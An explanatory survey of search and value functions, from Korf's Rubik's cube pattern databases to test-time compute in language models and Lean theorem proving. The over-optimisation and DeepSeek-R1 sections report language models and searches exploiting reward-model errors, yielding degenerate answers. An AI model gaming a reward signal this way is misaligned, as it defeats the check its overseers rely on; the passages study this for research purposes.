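Errors in some value functions can slow the search but can never make it miss the solution. Korf (1997) used such a function to find the shortest solutions to scrambled cubes in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, and the search has a branching factor of about 13.

Korf's program looked for solutions within a move limit and raised the limit by one whenever it found none. It abandoned a line when the number of moves already made plus the estimated number still needed exceeded the limit. The estimate was never higher than the true number, so the program could not discard a shortest solution.

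A simple estimate, based on how far the edge pieces were from their proper places, averaged 5.5 moves. Searching to a depth of 18 moves with this estimate would have taken over 250 years on Korf's workstation. He replaced it with pattern databases, which are tables of exact answers to simplified versions of the puzzle. For the first table, the program worked backwards from the solved cube and recorded how many moves it takes to solve each of the about 88 million arrangements of the eight corner pieces. Two more tables covered six edge pieces each, and the program used the largest of the three numbers as its estimate.

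The tables took about an hour to build and filled 82 megabytes. They raised the average estimate to 8.9 moves, which cut the time for a full depth-18 search to less than four weeks, a more than 3,000-fold reduction. The same tables work for every scrambled cube. Korf solved ten random cubes, none of which needed more than 18 moves.

The branching factor stayed at about 13, and the tables saved time by reducing the effective depth of the search. Korf proposed that the number of positions searched is roughly the number of arrangements of the cube divided by the number of table entries. This predicts 250 billion positions, and the searches on his ten cubes averaged 353 billion. If the rule holds, doubling the memory roughly halves the search time.

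Larger tables would have given a more accurate value function, but they would have had to go on disk, where each lookup took about ten milliseconds. The program would then have examined 100 positions per second instead of 700,000. To make up for this, the disk would have needed to hold about 7,000 times as much as main memory. At the time it held only about ten times as much, so the whole search would have been slower.

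### Exchange rates between training and search

Few problems split so neatly into smaller ones with exact answers. For other problems, the value function usually has to be learned, and training it takes most of the compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search this training replaces in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, then tested saved versions with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

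On a 9-by-9 board, ten times as much training let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. The saving stopped once the search tree was down to a single position. Every network supplied both a policy and a value function, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the saving.

A program is trained once but searches on every move. At Jones's rate, training with ten times as much compute reduces total compute if the original program would use more than about ten times its training compute on search over its lifetime.

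Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a general rule for dividing compute between training and search. If β orders of magnitude more training replace α orders of magnitude of search, reaching a given level of performance takes the least total compute when a fraction α/(α + β) of it goes to training. Jones's figures give α = log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18 and β = 1, so training should take about 54%.

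Estimates for language models are similar but much less controlled. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that ten times more test-time compute is often worth three to ten times more pre-training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate based on benchmark results from many models. To score 70% on a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, or word fragments, while those with ten times more training compute needed 111,300.

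Ruiloba Portilla equates each order of magnitude of training compute with 1.4 orders of magnitude of test-time compute, which would be a factor of 25. However, these token counts differ by a factor of only 14, close to Jones's 15. Models with less training compute also tend to be smaller and use less compute per token, so the difference in actual computation may be even smaller.

The rate at which inference compute can replace training compute varies by model and task. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* says the exchange works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped improving beyond some number of tokens in every period. The larger of two related models gained about five times as much per extra token on a scientific programming test, while the smaller gained more on another benchmark. In the mathematical model in *Demystifying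 LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra attempts are worth more than extra training when the evaluator is good and the task is easy enough, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

Repeated sampling also changes which model is worth training. The compute for each attempt is roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters, so a model a tenth the size can make ten times as many attempts with the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) included this compute when they fitted pass@k for 106 small models in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. For a fixed training budget, the best choice became a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual guideline of 20 tokens per parameter. Their models all had fewer than a billion parameters and their tasks were simple, so applying this result to today's largest models is an extrapolation.

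### Over-optimisation

Heavy search can make a flawed value function less reliable. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but scores higher than any good answer. A program that generates ten answers and picks the one with the highest score will choose a bad answer of this kind about 1% of the time. With a thousand answers it will do so 63% of the time, and with ten thousand almost always. A higher score then no longer means a better answer, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

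Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for best-of-n. Human judgements would have been too expensive at this scale, so they used a learned evaluator with six billion parameters to define an answer's true quality. They then trained evaluators with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to predict its preferences. For each value of n, a smaller evaluator picked the best of n answers and the large one gave the true score. As n grew, the true score first rose and then fell, following the formula

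R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here R is the improvement over an average answer, and d measures how far selection has shifted the answers from what the language model normally writes. The constants α and β depend on the evaluator. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the chosen answer is no better than an unselected one. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Between those two values of n, d rises only from about 2.4 to 3.2, so the damage builds slowly as attempts increase. Larger evaluators and those trained on more data generally led to better answers.

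Ordinary random noise cannot explain the fall. If the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, answers with higher scores are still better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues concluded that some other kind of error must be involved. Rare but large overestimates, like those in the example above, would be enough to cause the fall.

More training data lets a search go further before this happens, but the returns diminish quickly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analysed a model in which answer quality is normally distributed and the evaluator learns from M pairwise comparisons of answers. The best achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where K is the square of Gao and colleagues' d. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so the number of attempts worth making grows at most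 roughly in proportion to M.

In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues raised M from 600 to 300,000 and generated up to 8,192 answers per question. This 500-fold increase in data multiplies √ln M by only 1.4. The formula fitted the results well, although ln M without the square root fitted almost as well.

Scoring unfinished work creates more opportunities for error, because an overrated dead end can displace a workable partial solution at any step. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, attribute such errors to the statistics of extreme values. Suppose the scores contain normally distributed noise, and a workable partial solution's true value is two standard deviations of that noise above the dead ends'. With ten dead ends, the largest upward error among them averages about 1.5 standard deviations,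 so the workable solution usually ranks first. With a thousand, it averages about 3.2, so a dead end usually ranks first.

Joo and Klabjan keep a set of partial solutions that have high scores but differ from one another, so that the search depends less on any one score. This improved guided search by 17–35% on average without retraining the language model or the value function.

### When deeper search makes play worse

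Minimax search has a similar weakness, because it chooses the highest or lowest estimate at every level and so tends to select wrong estimates. Suppose an evaluation function is wrong about 10% of positions, with independent errors. If a move wins against both of the opponent's two possible replies, the search will score it as a win only if the function is right about both resulting positions, which happens 81% of the time. Searching one ply further therefore raises the error rate for this move from 10% to 19%.

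In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) proved that deeper search makes decisions more and more random in infinitely many game trees. As the search deepens, the moves more often receive the same minimax value, so the program has to choose between them at random.

Chess programs nevertheless improve when they search deeper. One explanation is that neighbouring positions tend to have similar values in real games, but not in the artificial games where researchers found the pathology. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) shows that a more suitable model of the evaluation error is enough to remove it. Nau's result is therefore more relevant to problems where nearby positions reveal little about one another than to chess.

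### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method that works on any problem with a fast verifier. It uses no knowledge of the particular problem, yet it is, in a precise sense, as good as any other method. It runs every possible computer program and gives shorter programs more time. In round k, each program of length l ≤ k bits runs for 2^(k−l) steps, and the verifier checks its output.

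The search tries programs in order of their length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of their running time, so one extra bit of length delays a program as much as a doubling of its running time. An 8-bit program that needs 1,024 steps therefore finishes in round 18, the same round in which an 18-bit program runs its first step.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) states that if some program of length l solves the problem in t steps, including the check, Levin's method takes at most about 2^l × t steps. The factor 2^l depends on the program but not on the size of the problem, so Levin search slows down no faster than the best algorithm as problems get larger. No value function can therefore beat it by more than a constant factor.

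But the constant is far too large for practical use. A 100-bit program is about as long as a dozen characters of text, much shorter than most useful programs, yet its constant is 2^100, or about 10^30. If that program solved the problem in a microsecond, the bound for Levin search would be around 4 × 10^16 years, about three million times the age of the universe.

Marcus Hutter found a way to avoid multiplying the whole running time by such a constant. His method in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* also searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast. On large enough inputs, it takes only about five times as long as the fastest algorithm whose speed it can prove. However, the bound Chedid gives for it still includes a fixed amount of time that is exponential in the length of the proof, so "large enough" can be far beyond any input a computer could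 handle.

In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin doubts that the constant has to be enormous. He points out that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove difficult theorems, and he infers that they must have guessing methods that are both efficient and fairly universal. In his analysis, every bit that a programming language wastes doubles the search time, so the constant depends on whether useful programs are short in the chosen language. He calls his optimism "just a feeling", and the mathematical question remains open.

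Training a model has much the same effect as choosing a better language. Finding a solution that a model produces with probability p is like searching through all descriptions of log₂(1/p) bits. For a random guess at the six-digit lock, that is about 20 bits. For a model that solves a problem of the same size in 2% of its attempts, it is fewer than six. Each further bit saved would halve the number of attempts needed.

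## Do language models reason better with guided search or with repeated sampling?

In 2024 researchers closely compared repeated sampling with value-guided search in language models. By early 2025, models trained to reason at length far outperformed the models in those experiments, largely because they had learned to search within a single attempt.

### Repeated sampling in 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 independent answers per problem from a range of models. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one of k answers solves (average pass@k). On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

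Sampling a cheap model repeatedly could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

The underlying model still limited what sampling could find. On programming-contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Models from the Pythia family solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts, probably because their training included less code.

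Software tests can pick out the correct program from many wrong ones. The school competition problems in the MATH benchmark have no such check, and extra samples barely improved the final answers there. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples from Llama-3-8B from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they chose one final answer by majority vote or with a learned evaluator, the largest improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

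The accuracy of majority voting levels off because extra samples only make the model's most common answer more certain to win. If the right answer turns up in 10% of samples and one wrong answer in 15%, the right answer may win a vote among ten samples, but it will almost never win among 10,000.

Coverage on MATH also counts every correct final answer, however the model reached it. Coverage for Pythia-160M, a tiny model for its time, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Many answers to MATH problems are small whole numbers, so some of these successes were probably lucky guesses.

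### Guided search in 2024

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, tested whether search guided by a value function could get better results from the same number of samples. They used Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems. They had the language model complete each partial solution several times, then trained a process reward model to predict the share of correct completions. They had first trained one on a public set of human ratings, but even best-of-N easily exploited its errors.

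Three methods used the reward model: best-of-N, beam search and lookahead search. The beam search kept the best quarter of the candidates at each step and wrote four continuations of each. Lookahead search generated up to three more steps before scoring each step, which should give a more accurate estimate but takes up to four times as much compute.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-N when the budget was small. As the budget grew towards 256 answers, its advantage shrank, and it often did worse than best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worst at any given budget. The searches had exploited weaknesses in the reward model, and some of the solutions they selected ended in repetitive steps with little content or were only one or two steps long. Gao and colleagues measured this same over-optimisation for best-of-N.

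The results also depended on difficulty, which Snell and colleagues measured by how often the model solved a problem in 2,048 attempts. On the easiest two-fifths of the problems, beam search got worse as its budget grew, but on the next two-fifths it consistently beat best-of-N. Neither method made much progress on the hardest fifth. Guidance helped most on problems where the model rarely found a correct solution by itself but could write the necessary steps.

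Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty nearly matched best-of-N while using 16 samples instead of 64. That count leaves out the 2,048 attempts used to estimate each problem's difficulty, so the method saves compute only if an estimate that takes much less compute works as well.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to revise its answers while looking at up to four earlier attempts. A chain of revisions did slightly better than the same number of independent attempts, even though the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Revision alone worked best on the easiest problems, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and independent attempts.

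### Why DeepSeek gave up on value functions

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), describes two kinds of guidance that the company tried and abandoned.

The first was a process reward model. General reasoning does not divide clearly into steps, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels were too unreliable, and people could not label enough steps. The language model also learned to exploit the reward model's errors during training, and retraining the reward model to prevent this required more computation and complicated training.

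The second was Monte Carlo tree search, modelled on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The developers split answers into parts, used a value network to guide a search over them, and trained both the policy and the value network on the results. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, so they limited how many the search could try at each point, which sometimes left it stuck on poor ones. They also could not train a value network accurate enough for each round of search to improve the next, as it had in Go.

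*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reward model ranked finished answers well and that tree search could improve answers when it had a value network trained in advance. Both methods failed when used to drive large-scale training, but the paper explicitly does not rule out either one.

DeepSeek instead used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm its researchers had published in 2024. For each training question, the model writes a group of 16 complete answers. A simple program gives each one a reward r, mainly according to whether the final answer is correct. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than its group:

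A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, without needing a network to estimate the value of unfinished answers.

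The more established algorithm, PPO, trains a value network for this purpose, usually about as large as the language model itself. The value network must predict the final reward from the text so far, which is especially hard for long reasoning because the language model may later reject what it has just written. In a test on a smaller model, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO. It nearly caught up when the developers changed a setting so that training measured the outcome by the finished answer's reward, instead of partly by the value network's predictions along the way.

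With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question if all 16 answers in the group are wrong, because every answer's score then equals the group average. When a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, a group of 16 contains a correct answer only 1.6% of the time.

### Search within a single attempt

The first version of the model, R1-Zero, learned to reason from this training alone, with no worked examples from people. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Its answers also grew much longer, and at one point in training it began to use "wait" far more often, usually just before checking or redoing earlier work.

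A long chain of thought lets the model do most of what a search program does, because the model can detect that an approach is failing and return to an earlier point. Earlier attempts stay in the text, so the next attempt can use what went wrong. Independent samples cannot do this, because each is generated without access to the others. The model also evaluates its own unfinished work, and training reinforces these evaluations only when they lead to correct final answers.

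DeepSeek compared long reasoning by its R1 model with majority voting by GPT-4o. On the 2024 AIME, voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with one answer. On a broader set of 2024 competition problems, voting over 16 answers barely improved GPT-4o's score, even though those answers together were longer than one answer from R1.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of long chains. R1 and GPT-4o are different models with different training, and a majority vote picks the right answer on only some of the problems for which at least one sample is correct. R1 still gained from repeated sampling. At least one of 64 attempts was correct on 90.0% of the AIME problems, and majority voting was correct on 86.7%.

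Long chains also take more time, because a model writes one word at a time but can generate separate samples at once. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured token use and time for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 500 MATH problems. Longer chains used fewer tokens than majority voting to reach a given accuracy, but parallel samples could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

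A model can also learn to search by training on complete searches. In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on search trees that included the failed branches. The model learned to list several next steps, mark the dead ends and continue the others separately. It solved every test problem in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. The same model solved 17% after training on correct solutions alone, and 47% after training on the whole search written as one continuous text.

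The benefit was much smaller on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, where the score rose from 55.8% to 61.6%. A program can generate every branch of the Game of 24, but nobody has a complete tree of the ways to reason about a word problem, so Kim and colleagues had to build approximate trees from a model's own samples.

### Value functions after R1

Work on value functions continued after DeepSeek's difficulties. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) scores fixed blocks of text, which avoids having to define a step. Its value network had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million reasoning traces. On competition mathematics, searching with this network and then taking a weighted vote gave better results than majority voting or best-of-N, and it needed less computation than majority voting to reach the same accuracy. The network was used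 only to guide a model that had already been trained, a use that *DeepSeek-R1* had left open.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best way to search depends on the language model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. With a method chosen to suit all three, a 7-billion-parameter model beat R1 on MATH and the AIME. Sampling without guidance can achieve something similar. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate R1, and it scored 55.5% on the AIME with one answer per problem and 83.3% with a majority vote over 64 answers, which is above R1's single-answer score.

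A search can also do without a separate evaluator. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) describes a search guided by the probabilities that the language model already assigns to its own steps. The program always extends the unfinished answer with the lowest ratio of length to probability, a rule related to Levin's universal search. On three kinds of puzzle, it matched or beat searches that used extra evaluations when budgets were small.

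The method guarantees a limit on the number of partial answers the search extends. Suppose a correct answer takes ten steps, the model gives each correct step a probability of 52%, and a verifier rejects wrong answers so that the search can continue. If the model's proposals always include the correct step, the search extends at most about 6,900 partial answers before it finds the correct answer. Repeated sampling would need about 690 attempts of ten steps on average, which is also about 6,900 steps. The guaranteed maximum is therefore no better than the average for sampling, and the search can save steps only by not rewriting the same beginnings.

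How a search uses its estimates can matter as much as their accuracy. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, March 2026) applied AlphaZero's search to Llama 2, an older model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K was 56.7% with 6,000 to 8,000 tokens per problem and fell to 53.6% with 16,000 to 18,000.

They found that the failed searches had spent most of their effort on a few steps and neglected the others. Larger budgets made this worse, because the program favoured whichever first step it had visited most. They replaced this rule with sequential halving. With eight possible first steps and 24 trials, the program tries each step once and drops the worse half, tries the remaining four twice each and drops the worse two, then tries the last two four times each. They also added random noise, called Gumbel noise, to vary which steps the program considered.

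With these changes, accuracy rose with every increase in budget, from 55.1% to 57.9% and then 58.4%. In a separate test, removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7. The language model and the value network stayed the same throughout, so the value network's errors alone cannot have caused the earlier decline.

Both versions of the tree search also beat best-of-32, which used the same value network to choose among finished answers. On the Game of 24, AlphaZero's search averaged 74% with at most 2,000 tokens, while best-of-32 averaged 54% with 2,500. An early mistake in this game can make 24 unreachable, so evaluating partial solutions helps. On GSM8K the advantage was only a few points, and generating at least eight times as much text raised the improved search's score by only 3.3 points.

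### Training a small model to suggest approaches

Samples from one model often repeat the same idea in slightly different words. A program can instead ask for several ideas first, then have the model attempt the problem with each one. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, September 2026) studies this approach under the name "concept guidance". One model lists concepts that might help, such as a theorem or a substitution, and another writes complete answers, each with one concept as a hint.

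Labiad and colleagues first repeated an earlier experiment that had reported large gains from concept guidance. That experiment had restricted plain sampling to the most likely words at each point, which made the sampled answers unusually similar. When Labiad and colleagues let both methods choose from a wider range of words, the gains disappeared, and concept guidance did slightly worse than plain sampling in 24 of 25 combinations of models. Guidance can therefore appear to help only because the baseline is weak.

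The earlier method also produced only about one concept per problem. Labiad and colleagues asked for up to ten concepts in a single response and tested them on problems that the answering model had failed all 100 times it tried. In this test, most combinations improved, by as much as 9.7 points on pass@50.

Next they trained the 7-billion-parameter model that suggests concepts. The 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers stayed fixed. For each training problem, the small model wrote eight lists of concepts, and the large model made 128 attempts with each list. A list's reward was the success rate of its best concept, and GRPO then made lists with higher rewards more likely.

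They tested the result on 1,000 hard problems, each of which the large model had failed 128 times in a row:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.23% | 19.0% |
| Ten general hints, the same for every problem | 0.32% | 22.6% |
| Concepts from the untrained 7B model | 0.77% | 28.9% |
| Concepts from the untrained 32B model | 0.82% | 33.8% |
| Concepts from the trained 7B model | 2.18% | 39.2% |

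Plain sampling solved 19% of the problems it had previously failed to solve, because a problem can go unsolved in 128 attempts and still have some chance of being solved. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, all 128 will fail 77% of the time, and another 128 attempts then have a 23% chance of solving the problem.

By the same arithmetic, a list of mostly useless concepts can help. Suppose one concept in ten raises the success rate on such a problem to 5% and the others reduce it to zero. The chance that at least one of thirteen attempts with the useful concept succeeds is then 49%, more than twice the chance with 128 attempts without concepts. In the experiment, spreading the 128 attempts over ten concepts instead of one raised pass@128 from 22.7% to 39.8%, while pass@1 hardly changed.

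Several checks suggest that the content of the concepts matters. When Labiad and colleagues paired each problem with concepts meant for another, pass@128 fell to 23.9%, about the same as with general hints. Only 0.44% of the concepts contained the answer. The trained model also helped Llama-3.3-70B, which was not used in its training, raising pass@128 on the same problems from 26.2% to 34.3%. On a second set of problems, the gain was much smaller, from 12.5% to 14.0%.

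Suggesting concepts adds less than 0.3% to the compute needed for 128 attempts, but training used a lot of compute. Each training problem required 1,024 answers from the large model and another 1,024 calls to grade them. Over 200 rounds of 64 problems, this comes to about 13 million answers. That would be enough for 128 attempts at each of about 100,000 problems, so the training makes sense only for heavy or repeated use.

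The small model never scores an unfinished answer, so it is not a value function. It improves the policy by changing which approaches the large model tries, and the rest of the process is still repeated sampling. The large models in these tests were not trained to write long chains of reasoning. Models that were, such as R1, already try several approaches in one attempt, so they may gain less from a list of suggestions.

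### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

GRPO can reinforce a correct solution only if the model has already produced one. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that this limits what such training can achieve. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mainly made rare successes common, while reducing the range of problems the models could solve at all.

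An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. But the trained model can never average above 50%, because it never solves the second problem, and with 14 or more attempts per problem the original model does better.

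One objection to pass@k is that it counts lucky answers as successes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, the trained models stayed ahead of their base models even with many attempts. The 57% that Pythia-160M reached on MATH suggests luck matters when the answer is a single number. It matters much less when a verifier checks the whole solution, as in programming with thorough tests or in formal proof.

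Another reply is that most experiments stopped training too early. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on varied problems. The trained model solved some tasks that the original had failed in every attempt. This is evidence of new ability, although the original might have succeeded with more attempts.

In DeepSeek's experiments, the benefit of reinforcement learning depended heavily on the original model. It did not meaningfully improve AIME scores for models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but it worked well on larger ones. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% through reinforcement learning and 72.6% by imitating R1's solutions. This fits the argument of Yue and colleagues, since R1's solutions could contain reasoning that the smaller model rarely or never produced on its own.

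Labiad and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the 7-billion-parameter model to answer their 1,000 hard problems directly. It solved 16.3% with one attempt and 24.7% with 128. The extra attempts multiplied its score by 1.5, compared with about 80 for the untrained 32-billion-parameter model. Training had evidently made the small model's attempts much more alike in which problems they could solve. But the larger model was bound to start with a low score because it had already failed these problems, and the experiment did not include the small model's results before training.

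Part of the dispute is over what counts as an ability. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in ten, the expected number of attempts needed to solve it falls from a million to ten, and a problem that was out of reach in practice becomes easy. Yue and colleagues would say the model already had this ability. Their warning matters more to someone who can run and check thousands of attempts, because a model that solves more problems on the first attempt may solve fewer when each problem gets ten thousand.

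## Which kind of search finds more machine-checked proofs?

A computer can check thousands of attempted Lean proofs without anyone reading them. Every step has to be valid, so lucky guesses don't count. Researchers can therefore compare search methods by how many theorems each one proves for the same amount of money.

### What Lean checks

A Lean proof is a series of tactics, commands that each carry out a small step of reasoning. Lean keeps a list of goals, the statements that still need a proof. A tactic may close a goal, change it or split it into several, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. A prover can also write "sorry" in place of a missing argument, and Lean temporarily accepts the gap so the prover can test an outline before filling in the details.

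This feedback is weaker than the clicks of Simon's defective safe, because Lean confirms that a step is valid, but a valid step may lead nowhere. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this misled its system on problems the system failed to solve. The system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. A proof outline like this can have only one gap left and still be no closer to a proof, so unfinished proofs are hard to judge even though Lean can easily check finished ones.

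Checking a proof also takes much less time than writing one. In the proving service that *Eureka* (2026) describes, Lean's checks took 9% of the running time and the language model's writing took 86%.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements. Contributors have fixed 291 that did not match the intended mathematics. A faulty statement is often easier to prove or disprove than the real one, so a count of solved open problems is reliable only if someone has checked the statements.

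### Tree search over proof steps

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's combination of policy, value function and tree search to proving theorems in Lean (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A move is a tactic, and a position is a set of goals still to be proved. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, matching a silver medallist's score.

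A year later, a system from the company Harmonic solved five of six problems. According to *Aristotle* (The Harmonic Team, 2025), one large network serves as both policy and value function. When different tactics lead to the same goals, the system merges the results, so it searches a graph instead of a tree.

Proof search resembles a two-player game. The program needs only one working tactic to prove a goal, but if that tactic produces several new goals, the program has to prove all of them. Suppose a tactic splits a goal into two, and the value function gives one a 90% chance of being provable and the other 20%. If the chances are independent, the tactic has an 18% chance of working. Aristotle picks the most promising tactic and then works on the least promising goal it produces, because any work on the easy goal is wasted if the hard one fails. It also tries to prove the negation of each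 goal so that it can abandon false ones.

In a second layer, a language model writes an informal argument, breaks it into lemmas and translates them into Lean for the graph search to prove. If the theorem remains unproved, the model revises the list of lemmas and tries again. In large runs, Harmonic also retrains the network on its own attempts at the problem.

### AlphaProof Nexus and its basic agent

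Tsoukalas and colleagues, most of them also at Google DeepMind, built several agents under the name AlphaProof Nexus. In the basic one, copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro work independently. Each copy edits a proof file, reads Lean's error messages and edits again. If a session ends without a proof, the model records what it learned in a comment in the file, and the next session continues from there.

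In the full agent, the copies share a database of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model ranks these proofs, up to seven at a time, by how plausible, clear and novel they are. The program turns the rankings into ratings like those of chess players, and then develops the unfinished proof with the highest value of

q + 0.2 · √V / (1 + v)

where q is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is the number of times the program has already chosen this proof, and V is the total number of choices among the 64 top-rated proofs. This is AlphaZero's selection rule without the policy term. The full agent can also ask AlphaProof to fill individual gaps.

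The team ran the full agent on 353 Lean statements of open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators posed. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on sequences such as the primes.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried simpler systems on the nine Erdős problems, and the basic agent solved all of them. When they compared costs on six of the problems, the full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder ones but about half as cost-efficient on the rest. AlphaProof's tree search, used alone, solved none of the nine. The basic agent also solved none when it ran on smaller Gemini models, so its success depended on a strong language model as well as the loop.

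The comparison favours the full agent because it covers only problems that agent had already solved, so it would miss any of the other 344 that the basic agent could solve. When the team planned the project, simple loops did poorly on competition problems, so they chose the full agent. They attribute the basic agent's later success to better language models and Lean's feedback.

### h1, a loop without a search plan

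*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well a simple loop could prove theorems. The program, also called h1, is a harness that gives a model tools for Lean and keeps it working. It does not tell the model how to divide up the theorem or which unfinished proof to extend.

The model edits one file, and Lean compiles it after every edit and returns the errors and remaining goals. The model can also search Lean's mathematical library and test fragments of code. When it submits the file or runs out of turns, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement. If the check fails, a second call to a language model summarizes the session's proven lemmas, failed approaches and useful library results. The first model then continues from the same file with this summary until it finds a proof or reaches its spending limit.

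The closest test of this design is a comparison with *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which imposes a detailed plan. A model draws up a blueprint, a graph of lemmas leading to the theorem. Separate provers work on the lemmas in parallel, and each sees only the results that its lemma may use. The model then revises the blueprint to account for any failures.

One blueprint assumed that doubling a number adds a zero to the end of its list of binary digits. Lean's library lists the digits in reverse order, so this was false. A prover disproved the claim using 5 as a counterexample, and the next revision corrected the claim and the lemmas that depended on it. Provers refuted at least one proposed lemma in 292 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American undergraduate competition. The first blueprints solved 200 of these problems, and up to sixteen rounds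 of revision raised the total to 508.

The table compares the two systems on PutnamBench. Costs are averages over all 672 problems, including those the system failed to solve.

| Problems solved | Goedel-Architect | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| 508 | $0.44 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.46 with DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| 597 and 598 | $1.47 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, using four attempts and informal proofs | $1.08 with DeepSeek V4 Flash |
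| 642 | $5.80 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $6.32 with Gemini 3.1 Pro |

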